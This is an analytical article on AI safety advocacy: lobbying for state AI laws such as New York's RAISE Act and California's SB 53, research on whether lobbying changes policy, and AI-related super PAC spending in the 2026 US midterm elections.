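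The one-in-three rate has a similar weakness, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The briefings persuaded some of the politicians who came, but that doesn't mean a third of Parliament would sign if ControlAI could reach everyone.

ControlAI says its work prompted two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. Its staff testified at the hearings alongside people from other AI safety organisations, including the Future of Life Institute. The debates and hearings are public, but the claim that ControlAI prompted them is its own. Debates and hearings don't oblige a government to act, and ControlAI's impact report lists moving from awareness to policy as a future task.

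Interest appears to have spread beyond the politicians ControlAI met. By one advocate's count in mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AI that matches human abilities or the risk of losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. That is only about 7% of Congress, and the advocate placed only about three of the 40 at the most committed level on a rough scale of concern.

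Lobbyists can't take credit for all of that increase, because AI changed so much in those years. The same advocate, who runs a think tank that briefs officials, conceded that Anthropic's Mythos model may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than every civil society group combined. Yet officials who worried about hacking after Mythos often didn't go on to consider other AI risks, and some asked whether it was all hype. In those meetings, lobbyists had to explain what the news did and didn't mean, which is hard without an existing relationship with the official.

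### Who shaped New York's RAISE Act?

State laws offer a better test, because anyone can compare a bill's successive versions. Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced AI models. The Secure AI Project, an AI safety group that works mainly on state legislation, worked closely with both.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it for six months. According to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), the bill would have required companies to publish safety plans and disclose major incidents, and barred them from releasing "high-risk models". Leading the Future, a super PAC with backers from the AI industry, argued that the bill would slow American progress and help China. In November it announced a multimillion-dollar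 campaign against Bores, who was running for Congress.

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Her changes replaced much of the text with language from SB 53, which California had enacted three months earlier.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
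| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first offence | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, repeat offence | $30 million | $3 million |
| New state office to oversee developers | No | Yes |

Safety advocates lost the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only part that could have stopped a company from doing what it wanted. The maximum fines also fell by 90%, and a $1 million fine matters to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars mainly because of the bad publicity.

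The bill's supporters kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's usual 15 days, and gained an office in the state's financial regulator. The deadline was in the bill before Hochul's changes, so the sponsors and the groups that helped them can reasonably claim credit for it. It is harder to say who deserves credit for the office, because it came out of private negotiations between the governor and the legislature.

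Advocates may have had more influence through California, where an outside group can formally sponsor a bill. Sponsoring usually means helping to write the bill and find votes for it. The Secure AI Project and Encode, a youth-founded AI advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53, the California law whose language Hochul borrowed.

But that language was a compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher California bill, SB 1047, which Encode had also co-sponsored. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, added transparency rules after the panel recommended them. The bill later lost a requirement for independent audits, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. Safety groups can fairly claim to have kept the issue alive after the veto and to have helped write the replacement, but the text also reflects the work of Newsom, his panel, Wiener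 and at least one AI company.

Both laws also depended on Congress not overriding them. Legis1 notes that Congress rejected two attempts to override state AI laws in 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied on the budget bill that contained the first attempt. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 after governors, state attorneys general and child safety campaigners objected. Given that margin, no single group's lobbying is likely to have decided the result.

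### How much do they spend?

AI companies spend far more on lobbying than AI safety groups do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Both spent a record amount in the third quarter. Anthropic spent another $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

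Those three third-quarter figures add up to $5.79 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a combined total of about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods, but that can't explain why the amounts they filed add up to less than POGO's total. POGO may also have counted reports from outside lobbying firms, whose fees should already be in the companies' own totals, so the lower figure is safer to use.

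The available totals for safety groups cover longer periods. Legis1 puts Americans for Responsible Innovation's spending at $2.81 million since April 2024. Congress.wiki, another site that compiles the official filings, lists much smaller amounts for Encode and the AI Policy Network.

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January–September 2026 | $5.64 million |
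| OpenAI | January–September 2026 | $3.75 million |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Since April 2024 | $2.81 million |
| Center for AI Policy | December 2023–March 2025 | $0.48 million |
| AI Policy Network | Four filings | $0.13 million |
| Encode | Three filings | $0.09 million |

Anthropic therefore spent twice as much in nine months as Americans for Responsible Innovation had reported since it began lobbying. The largest technology companies spend even more. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than the combined totals of the four safety groups in the table. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

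The imbalance exists in the EU too. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society groups.

These comparisons exaggerate the difference in some ways, because companies lobby on many subjects besides safety. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) lists copyright among OpenAI's subjects, and 6G networks and quantum computing among Nvidia's. The safety groups' totals also leave out most of their lobbying in the states, where the RAISE Act and SB 53 came from.

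POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. But Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a non-profit that has registered to lobby, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. In the third quarter Anthropic lobbied on the AI Overwatch Act, a bill on chip exports that also appears in the July report linked to the AI Policy Network. The filings don't show whether the company and the safety group asked for the same changes.

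## What does research show about whether lobbying changes policy?

AI companies outspend safety groups, but spending more doesn't reliably win federal policy disputes. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed 98 randomly chosen federal issues for four years and found that the richer side lost about as often as it won. Policy usually stayed the same, which favours opponents of new rules.

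### Money and winning

Research on lobbying often focuses on famous fights, in which the government usually took some action. To avoid this bias, Baumgartner and colleagues sampled organisations from the federal lobbying register, giving busier ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each organisation which issue they had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers who treat nursing home residents.

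Between 1999 and 2002 the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, whether or not those people worked together. Where they could compare the sides, the side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted 52% of the time, and the side that gave more to election campaigns did so 47% of the time.

The team also combined ten measures of a side's resources, including money, lobbyists and members, into one index. Its correlation with success after four years was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Resources therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in success (0.08 squared).

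Money mattered more when the researchers compared each side with its opponents and controlled for other factors, such as the president's position. Moving from the poorest fifth to the richest fifth, relative to opponents, raised the chance of success within two years from 17% to 32% for a side that wanted change and from 76% to 94% for a side defending existing policy. After four years, richer sides that wanted change no longer had an advantage.

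One side rarely had far more resources than the other. When the side seeking change had that advantage, policy changed in five of 12 cases, about the same rate as on all issues with organised groups on both sides. When the defenders of existing policy had it, the policy survived in six of seven cases. These numbers are small, but they suggest that greater resources help more in blocking change than in producing it.

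The link is weak partly because a well-funded campaign alarms its opponents, who then raise money of their own, and partly because rich and poor groups often end up on the same side. During a dispute over cheap AIDS drugs for Africa, the main drug industry association faced ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But many other citizen groups and President Clinton agreed with ACT UP. When Congress dropped the proposal, Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

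Comparing one AI company's lobbying spending with one safety group's can therefore mislead. In the 2025 fight over state AI laws, for instance, Americans for Responsible Innovation had a wide range of allies. Such broad coalitions did fairly well in the 98-issue study. Business won nine and lost seven of its fights against citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations, but won nine of its eleven fights against labour unions.

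The study can't show that lobbying money is useless, because groups spend more when they expect a hard fight, which could hide a real benefit. The sample also leaned towards issues that involved Congress and probably missed some lawsuits and technical regulations, so the study is less useful to an AI safety group that works mainly on an agency's testing standards.

### Why existing policy usually survives

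After two years, policy had not changed at all on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years the figure was 58, with modest changes on 13 issues and major ones on 27.

Part of the explanation is that a new law has to pass many stages, and its opponents need to stop it at only one. If a bill has a 70% chance at each of five stages (a committee, two chambers, a negotiation between them and the president's signature), its overall chance is about 17%. Lobbying that raised the chance at one stage to 90% would raise the overall chance to only about 22%.

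A bill can fail even if nobody organises against it. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes an attempt to abolish a 3% telephone tax that Congress introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies, consumer groups and much of the public wanted to end the tax. The House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ran out. By the next session, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

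Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying. A group that won favourable rules ten years ago can now spend its money protecting them. It may lose an occasional policy dispute and still have gained much more than it has lost, so a study of new disputes alone will understate how much its wealth has influenced policy.

In AI, the advantage of defending existing policy mostly helps opponents of regulation. No federal law requires a licence to build the most advanced models, so a company that opposes licensing gets what it wants if Congress does nothing. The reverse is true in states that have already passed safety laws. Opponents of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act now have to persuade the state legislature to repeal the law or Congress to override it, and safety groups can benefit from delay. Even a weakened state law is therefore worth more to safety groups than its provisions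 alone.

The president can overcome much of the advantage that existing policy has. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving for two years if the administration wasn't seeking change, but only 29% if it was. Challengers' chance of success fell from 24% to 6% when the administration opposed them. Presidents also choose causes that look winnable, so these figures may overstate their influence. Even so, an AI safety group with dozens of allies in Congress may achieve less than one that persuades a few people in the White House.

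Lobbying is also slow. On 62 of the issues, lobbyists were active before the researchers' first two-year study period and remained active after it. Ten issues had no policy change in the first two years but a major one in the next two. The Center for AI Policy's two years of meetings may have been too short a trial to judge its approach.

When policy did change, major changes were twice as common as modest ones. This gives some support to the strategy of drafting ambitious bills and waiting for an opportunity, since legislators who make time for an issue often do more than adjust the details. But they may also make a major change that safety groups dislike.

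### Messages from constituents

Experiments can isolate the effect of lobbying because researchers choose at random which legislators a campaign will contact. In a 2009 study in New Hampshire, a coalition seeking smoke-free workplaces asked its supporters to email some legislators and not others. Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, reports that the emails increased support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. The sample was 120 legislators, according to Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, a review by the head of an education advocacy group.

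Each targeted legislator received only about three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents about 3,000 people. The same number of emails per constituent in a US House district would be nearly 800.

The estimate is imprecise because there were only 120 legislators. If half of them received emails, and 70% of that half supported the bill compared with 50% of the others, the difference would be just 12 votes, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 37 percentage points. Estimates from small experiments also tend to be too large, because only a large effect stands out clearly from chance.

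The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011 and covered all 148 state legislators. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described a bill that would make schools adopt anti-bullying policies, and offered to connect them to their legislator's office. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, found that legislators in the targeted group were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

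Under the assumptions of the New Hampshire example, a simple comparison of two groups couldn't distinguish a 12-point effect from zero. Bergan and Cole used a more precise comparison, and their result was statistically significant. They grouped legislators by party, chamber, past votes and similar characteristics before assigning them at random, and adjusted for such differences afterwards.

The Michigan experiment also varied the number of calls, assigning some legislators 22 and others 33 or 65. The larger numbers had no detectable extra effect. In an account of the experiment, Bergan suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators rarely hear from constituents except on a few prominent issues.

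A later experiment had similar results. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that Yan (2020) found no effect on state legislators from a phone call by an interest group's staff, but some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. This suggests that an AI safety group with a small budget should prioritise asking supporters in a legislator's district to call over sending another staff member.

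The content of a message may also matter. Bergan and two colleagues asked local officials across the US to judge an email about the minimum wage from an imaginary constituent. Officials who disagreed with the writer thought the writer understood the issue less well, was less sincere and was more likely to have sent a form letter. Citing a study raised their rating of the writer's understanding more than just claiming to have read a lot did. The experiment measured officials' opinions of the writer, not their votes.

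Sustained local organising has some experimental support too. Magee describes a trial in 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, where organisers campaigned for two and a half years against alcohol sales to young people. They held 1,518 one-to-one meetings and recruited 2,415 residents. Police forces, shops and event organisers changed their practices, and bars and shops became less likely to serve young people. Because these were local institutions, the trial is better evidence of what PauseAI's local groups might achieve with a city council than with Congress.

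### Access for donors

A campaign contribution can help a group reach more senior people. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In 2013 the group emailed 191 congressional offices, asking each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members. All of these members had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a third of the offices this. It described them to the other offices as "local constituents".

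| Most senior person at the meeting | Told they were constituents | Told they were donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Mentioning donations had little effect on whether a group got a meeting, but a large effect on whom it met. The percentages in the second row represent eight of 64 offices and three of 127. The gap is too large to attribute to chance, though its exact size is uncertain.

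The emails didn't describe the visitors as donors to that particular politician. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, most of the visitors were small donors, so the experiment may understate the access major donors get.

Earlier laboratory experiments had found a smaller role for money. Magee describes two in which congressional staff chose which meeting requests to put in an imaginary diary. Being a constituent greatly improved someone's chances, but links to a political action committee did not. These findings are compatible with the CREDO experiment's, because everyone in that experiment was a constituent. An AI safety group would therefore do well to bring constituents, ideally ones who donate.

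Nobody knows whether the better meetings changed anything. Congress never voted on the bill. Nine of the 191 members cosponsored it during the experiment, the same proportion of each group, and several of the nine had never answered the emails.

### Does expertise persuade legislators?

Many AI safety organisations have neither large memberships nor many political donors, and offer expertise instead. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists to test what expertise can do. One was a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans in a Southern state. The others represented a private college and an association of colleges in a Northern state.

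The veteran briefed legislators in person on bills chosen at random, and the researchers counted how many bills the legislators then cosponsored. The college lobbyists sent legislators research about student aid and building grants, and asked them to tweet their support.

| Experiment | How the lobbyist gave the information | Public support without it | Public support with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans, March 2016 | Meeting | 16.3% | 13.5% |
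| College, May 2016 | Email | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| College, January 2017 | Email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| College association, March 2018 | Email | 0% | 0% |

None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The January 2017 experiment repeated the previous one in the same legislature, and legislators who received the research in both years were no more supportive than those who never received it.

In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave the same briefings to other legislators, who supported 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that non-partisan staff may have more credibility than outside advocates.

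But the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the raw figures. By chance, the staffer briefed people unusually often on two bills that were already popular. After the researchers allowed for differences between bills, the staffer's estimated effect shrank from about 10 points to 4 (95% confidence interval roughly −2 to 10). The veteran's estimated effect was −1.2 points (about −5 to 3). These ranges overlap, so the experiment alone doesn't prove that the staffer was more persuasive. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier found an increase of about 5 points, which makes a real effect more likely.

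The tests with college lobbyists also have weaknesses. Tweets were so rare that the difference in May 2016 depended on three of the 210 legislators. In that experiment and its repeat, the comparison group also got an email asking for a tweet, so the researchers measured the effect of adding research to a request, not the effect of lobbying as a whole.

The experiments also began late, after legislators had mostly settled the wording of the bills. Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as free labour predicts little effect at that stage, because the lobbyist is trying to persuade many legislators instead of helping an ally draft or amend a bill. The Center for AI Policy's three accepted edits were help with drafting or amending, which these experiments didn't test.

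Lobbying that relies on personal relationships may work better. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Grose and others (2022), which found that lobbying legislators' staff raised public support for an education budget item by 12 points. The lobbying worked when the lobbyist took the staff member to dinner, but not when they talked in the capitol building.

A research group should therefore give its work to people legislators already trust, such as committee staff or a legislature's own researchers. It can't assume legislators will trust it as much just because it doesn't lobby. The successful staffer worked inside the legislature, whereas even a strictly neutral institute such as Epoch AI is an outsider with its own funders.

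### The price of changing a vote

*Writing Your Representatives*, a post on an effective altruism forum, uses the New Hampshire and Michigan experiments to estimate what a message campaign would cost. It estimates that one message shifts support by less than the experiments found, then uses past congressional votes to work out how often a shift of that size would change the result. For Congress, it increases the number of messages to allow for the larger population, then doubles that number because members hear from so many people.

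| | Michigan legislature | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per changed outcome, median | 17,000 | 2.2 million |
| 90% range | 6,200 to 130,000 | 810,000 to 17 million |
| Cost per changed outcome, median | $440,000 | $58 million |
| 90% range | $31,000 to $3.8 million | $4 million to $500 million |

The cost is mainly the value of volunteers' time, at about $26 a message. The author assumes that volunteers write their own letters and earn more than average. Form letters would take about a tenth of the time but probably have less influence.

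Suppose a campaign sends 22 messages to each of Michigan's 148 legislators, or 3,256 in total. Dividing by 17,000 gives a 19% chance of changing the outcome, for about $84,000. By the same method, sending 65 messages to each legislator, or 9,620 in total, gives a 57% chance for about $249,000. But in the experiment, 65 calls worked no better than 22, so the additional $165,000 might buy nothing. The average cost per message is therefore a poor guide to the value of sending more.

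The extrapolation from Michigan to Congress is also doubtful. The congressional figure is 129 times the Michigan one, although the US has only about 34 times as many people. Using a multiplier of 68, double the population ratio, would reduce the estimate to about 1.2 million messages and $30 million. The post's figure would fit a state of about 5 million people, half Michigan's population. No experiment has shown that influence shrinks in proportion to population.

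By the post's figures, ControlAI's 195,000 messages calling for a ban on superintelligence would have about a 9% chance of changing a vote in Congress. But the model assumes that everyone is writing about a bill that is about to come to a vote. Even if all the messages went to Congress, each member would receive about 365 on average. The post estimates that each office now receives perhaps 3,000 contacts a week, so 365 messages would be less than a typical working day's mail.

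Even if lobbying changes a vote, the bill may not become law. California's SB 1047, for example, was vetoed. If a bill had a one-in-four chance of becoming law after the vote, the cost per law in Michigan would rise from $440,000 to $1.76 million. Opponents can also organise their own callers, which neither the model nor the experiments account for.

The author still thinks message campaigns are good value, and would pay $58 million for a federal version of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but holds this view only weakly to moderately. The evidence conflicts on whether lobbying would be a better use of the money. Senior congressional staff said in a survey that personal letters from constituents influenced them more than lobbyists did, but lobbyists told the author the opposite. Staff have an obvious reason to say they listen to voters, as lobbyists do to say lobbying works.

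### Applying the findings to AI

These experiments dealt with smoking, bullying, a chemical, veterans and student aid, not AI, and in most of them legislators had little reason to fear a national controversy. Bergan warns that constituents' messages would presumably have less effect on an issue that gets more publicity and divides the parties.

Some AI bills still resemble the Michigan bill. A state proposal on reporting AI incidents may attract few calls and no firm party position, so 20 constituents could influence legislators. But party leaders, donors and some of the world's richest companies would all press members to take a side on a federal ban on superintelligence, and the experiments give almost no basis for predicting what effect another thousand emails would have.

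Publicity doesn't necessarily hurt a group that wants change. In the 98-issue study, policy changed substantially on four of the seven most prominent issues and seven of the 29 least prominent. The difference could be due to chance, and most of the changes on prominent issues were presidents' own priorities.

Publicity does not reliably make legislators follow public opinion either. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. Legislators did not reliably vote more like their constituents when media attention was greater or elections were more competitive. The results fit better with voters choosing legislators who already share their views than with legislators changing their positions for fear of losing. Polls showing public concern about AI may therefore change fewer legislators' votes than campaigners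 hope.

Warning of catastrophe can also make it harder to recruit people to write to or call legislators. Magee describes an experiment in which Levine and Kline emailed about 100,000 people about climate change. Adding a warning about food supplies or personal health increased readers' support for environmental policies, but reduced the number who signed a petition by 15% and 13% respectively. In a later experiment, describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures. If people respond to AI in the same way, a warning about extinction could persuade readers but make fewer of them willing to contact a legislator.

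## Did spending on the 2026 US elections bring influence?

Lobbyists have to work with whichever legislators voters elect. If few of those legislators care about AI safety, free research and drafting help will achieve little, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. In 2026 supporters of AI safety tried to get more allies into office by spending tens of millions of dollars on the US midterm elections. Many joined in because their opponents were already spending.

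### Why they moved into elections

In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. Other politicians could see that they might lose theirs if they opposed the industry. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* argues that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, tried to give politicians the same warning about opposing the AI industry.

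Leading the Future launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws. Like Fairshake, it supports candidates in both parties and mostly advertises about subjects other than AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a plan to run advertisements about the economy and immigration, even if they never mentioned AI.

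In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), several donors on the other side explained why they had begun giving. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, started after seeing Leading the Future raise money. Eliosoff feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich group could punish them for speaking. Other donors gave similar reasons and said that party and particular policies mattered less to them.

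### Who paid on each side

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Carson also co-founded the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The network's central organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that funds three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Public First PAC, which supports both.

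Public First Action's best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic. When it made its first gift in February, Anthropic (2026) noted that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards. In July, Anthropic (2026) said its gifts totalled $40 million and that none of the money could be used to influence a candidate's election. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Anthropic also set up AnthroPAC, a conventional political committee that can give directly to candidates. Anthropic's employees fund it, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) puts the legal limit at $5,000 a person each year.

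Guardrails Alliance, a separate super PAC, opposes candidates who take money from the AI industry. It launched in June 2026 with $5 million from technology workers and unions (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), and by October it and its sister non-profit had raised $11.7 million.

Some researchers donated as individuals. Public First's named donors include Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Curi also lists donations from researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. At least one OpenAI employee was therefore paying to elect candidates whom a network funded by the company's president might oppose.

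OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave Leading the Future $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

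### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $140 million | Money that Leading the Future said donors had committed |
| $76 million | Money its main committee had received by 14 October |
| $54 million | The least that its network spent on the elections |
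| $80 million | Money that Public First Action said it had raised by 30 June |
| $63 million | Public First's own count of what it spent on the elections |
| $24.3 million | Transfers from Public First Action to its three super PACs, in filings up to early November |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races, by one tracker's count |

Leading the Future probably never received all of the $140 million. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz gave $75 million between them, which is almost exactly what the main committee took in. The network spent at least $54 million and finished with just over $20 million. Those two figures add up to about $75 million, so they can be explained without another $60 million or so. Brockman also backed out of a second $25 million gift.

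Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that $47 million of the $52 million the main committee paid out went to other committees. Adding that $52 million to the cost of the advertisements those committees bought would count much of the same money twice.

On the other side, Scripps News reported in September that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. But Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported the same total on 30 June, when Anthropic had given only its first $20 million. If the June figure was right, Anthropic's second $20 million, given in July, brought the total to at least $100 million, and Anthropic's share was at most 40%.

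Public First's $63 million is harder to check. It and Leading the Future's $54 million add up to $117 million, far more than the $79 million that the tracker, Tech Influence Watch, found for all AI super PACs. Public First may have counted advertisements about AI policy that praised a politician without telling viewers how to vote. Public First Action ran one in New Jersey that asked viewers to call Congressman Josh Gottheimer and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Leading the Future's total also includes at least one race for governor, which the tracker would have left out.

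### The Alex Bores primary

The two networks mostly avoided each other's races. The main exception was New York's 12th congressional district, a wealthy, safely Democratic part of Manhattan whose representative, Jerry Nadler, was retiring. The winner of the June Democratic primary was almost certain to replace him. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025.

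Leading the Future began campaigning the next month against Bores, the only candidate it opposed. WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* describes an early advertisement claiming that laws like the RAISE Act would produce a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Later advertisements attacked Bores for his past job at the data company Palantir and for help he received from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 on Bores's first campaign for the state assembly in 2022.

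Public First's advertisements did talk about AI. *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes one that told voters Bores, as a computer engineer, had seen the dangers of unregulated AI and written a law to deal with them. Two other super PACs, DREAM NYC and You Can Push Back, joined in. DREAM NYC got much of its money from AI workers, including one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive, funded You Can Push Back.

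| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Public First) | Over $13 million | Support Bores |
| You Can Push Back | $3.3 million | Support Bores |
| DREAM NYC | $2.5 million | Support Bores |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Over $8 million | Oppose Bores |
| Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million | Support Micah Lasher |

Bores lost to Lasher, another member of the state assembly, who won about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, came third with 10.8%, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

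Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and supporters of AI safety spent more than twice that to support him. But Lasher also had $10 million from Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, which brought the total against Bores to about $18 million, compared with roughly $19 million for him. Lasher had also worked for both Nadler and Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him.

Bores was already an underdog when Leading the Future entered the race, with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, implying a 10% chance that he would win. By the day before the vote, the implied chance was 31%. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind, but by May all the polls put the gap at four points or less, and some showed him ahead. The attacks brought him national press coverage, and most of the supportive spending came late, so nobody can tell how much the attacks or the support contributed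 to his rise.

Leading the Future helped to beat him but may not have gained an ally in Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and supported a national halt to building data centres. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat.

The campaign was mainly supposed to frighten other candidates, but in that respect it seems to have backfired. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the ten days around the primary. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman withdrew his second gift in September. Ron Conway, an investor and the only named Democratic donor in the network, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. The two networks had spent $21.3 million on this one contest, 42% of their total spending on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge,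 2026).

### Why the win rates mislead

According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates (59%) won in the November election. Leading the Future had won 41 of 48 races (85%), with two still uncalled, including the Mississippi Senate race. Winning both would bring its total to 43 (90%).

Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway, which makes it look far more successful. Stan puts its general election spending at about $10 million, most of it in safe seats. Suppose a candidate has a 95% chance of winning a safe seat and a 40% chance of winning a competitive one, and that neither network's money makes any difference.

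| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seats backed | 40 | 6 |
| Expected wins there, at 95% | 38 | 5.7 |
| Competitive seats backed | 8 | 11 |
| Expected wins there, at 40% | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| **Expected wins in total** | **41.2 of 48** | **10.1 of 17** |

These invented figures almost exactly match both networks' actual results. The networks' win rates could therefore have differed this much just because they chose different seats, even if their spending changed no votes. The true mix of seats was probably different, but a fair test would still have to compare each result with what would have happened without the money.

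Money can matter more in a safe seat's primary, where the candidates belong to the same party and many voters know little about them. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It spent $877,000 supporting Aaron Flint in a Republican primary in Montana, which he won by 30 points. A margin that large suggests Flint, whom President Trump had endorsed, might have won without the group's help.

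Public First's most plausible success of this kind was in North Carolina, where it spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee against a progressive challenger. The Bloomberg report calls her primary win narrow, and if it was, the money could have decided it. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler write in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that she won easily.

### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

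Two of the winning candidates Public First backed had already written major AI laws. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in the House after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, won the state's 8th district after making that work central to his campaign.

Wiener and Rutinel will probably be more useful to AI safety groups than a typical ally. A legislator who has already fought for an AI bill doesn't need the basics explained and has a reason to put staff time into the next one. Rutinel's win also shows that a candidate can campaign on AI regulation in a general election and win. But both had built their reputations in state politics before Public First spent anything on them, so the money may have added little.

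Their influence will be limited at first. Before the New York primary, Molly White, the researcher who runs Tech Influence Watch, told NPR in reference to Bores that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have an enormous effect on AI regulation in the next few years. The same applies to Wiener and Rutinel.

### Anger at AI, a national swing or the money?

Voters were unhappy about AI. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports another exit poll result, that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan.

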